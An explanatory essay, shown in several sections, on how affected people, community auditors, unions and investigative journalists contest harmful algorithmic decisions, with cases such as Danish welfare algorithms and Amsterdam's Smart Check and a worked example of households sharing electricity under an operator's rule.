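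Official complaint channels sometimes work only for people with connections. When Facebook restricted the accounts of some users in Bangladesh and their appeals failed, several asked people they knew at the company for help. Success can also be temporary. Twitter changed its picture cropping after users exposed its bias, but Elon Musk later disbanded the company's AI ethics team.

DeVrio and colleagues did not try to measure which responses work, and their cases come from research, news and social media, where failures that drew little attention seldom appear. They expect pressure to bring wider change than self-protection, which is plausible because self-protection leaves the system unchanged. They also note that ordinary people can rarely control the decisions even when organisations let them take part in AI.

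These tactics carry over unevenly to a shared scheme. If D's household stops requesting electricity in protest, the operator loses nothing on a night like the first, because the other three households still take all the electricity. Sending false reports would hurt C more than the operator. Withdrawing works only if most households do it together, including those that do well under the present rule.

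### Auditors and representatives

Someone with more time, expertise or legal standing can take up a citizen's finding. The Southampton group now allows for this. In *Written evidence submitted by The Citizen-Centric AI Systems Team* (2024), Kiden, Yazdanpanah and Stein told the UK Parliament that citizens "or citizen representatives" should be able to monitor AI systems. They also proposed complaint tools and non-profit trusts to represent communities while an AI system is being developed.

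The Eticas Foundation's *Community-led AI Audits* describes a method the foundation pioneered, in which community members identify a system that harms them and work with auditors to learn how it operates and who is responsible for it. They then gather evidence from volunteers' records, experiments and public data, and use it in campaigns, proposals to regulators or lawsuits. Much of this is possible without the operator's cooperation, unlike an audit that the operator sets up through a tool such as PHAWM's workbench. Community members can also question whether the system should exist. But the operator can ignore the results unless a regulator, a court or bad publicity puts pressure on it to respond.

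Unions can bring pooled evidence and bargaining power, as the organisers who worked with Uber drivers on their trip records did. The Platform Work Directive lets workers' representatives consult an expert of their choice, and large platforms must pay for the expert. Consumer organisations can bring collective actions over breaches of the AI Act, so one person doesn't have to spend years in court as CK did.

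Expert investigators can connect what people experience with how a program works. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, describes how Amnesty International did this with Danish welfare algorithms. One person investigated for fraud compared the experience to sitting "at the end of the gun". Amnesty also learned that a program for predicting whether claimants were really single considered "unusual" living patterns. Neither a claimant nor a technical auditor would necessarily have known both how frightening the system was and that it used this criterion.

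The Smart Check investigation shows how outsiders can test a system when privacy law prevents them from seeing the data. Amsterdam gave the journalists its code, ran their tests on applicants' records, and returned only totals. The tests showed that the program was more likely to wrongly flag parents, a group the city had not checked. Such openness is unusual. In earlier investigations, agencies had delayed requests for months or even years, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*.

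The method also depends on trusting the city, which could have made up the totals. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of this, but the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. A data protection authority could repeat the tests on the original records, since the GDPR lets it demand whatever data it needs for its work.

Representatives can crowd out the people they represent, because they have to choose their cases. An organisation looking for a pattern across thousands of people may never take up D's 8 kWh, so households also need a way to complain directly.

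The four households' contract with the operator could, for example, require it to answer in writing within two weeks and let an auditor chosen by the households rerun any night's allocation. If the operator had broken its stated rule, it would pay for the electricity a household lost. On the night when the hidden bonus for premium customers left D 8 kWh short, the operator would owe D for all 8 kWh. It would owe nothing for the first night, because the mistake was in D's own agent. D would need a similar contract with the company that made the agent.
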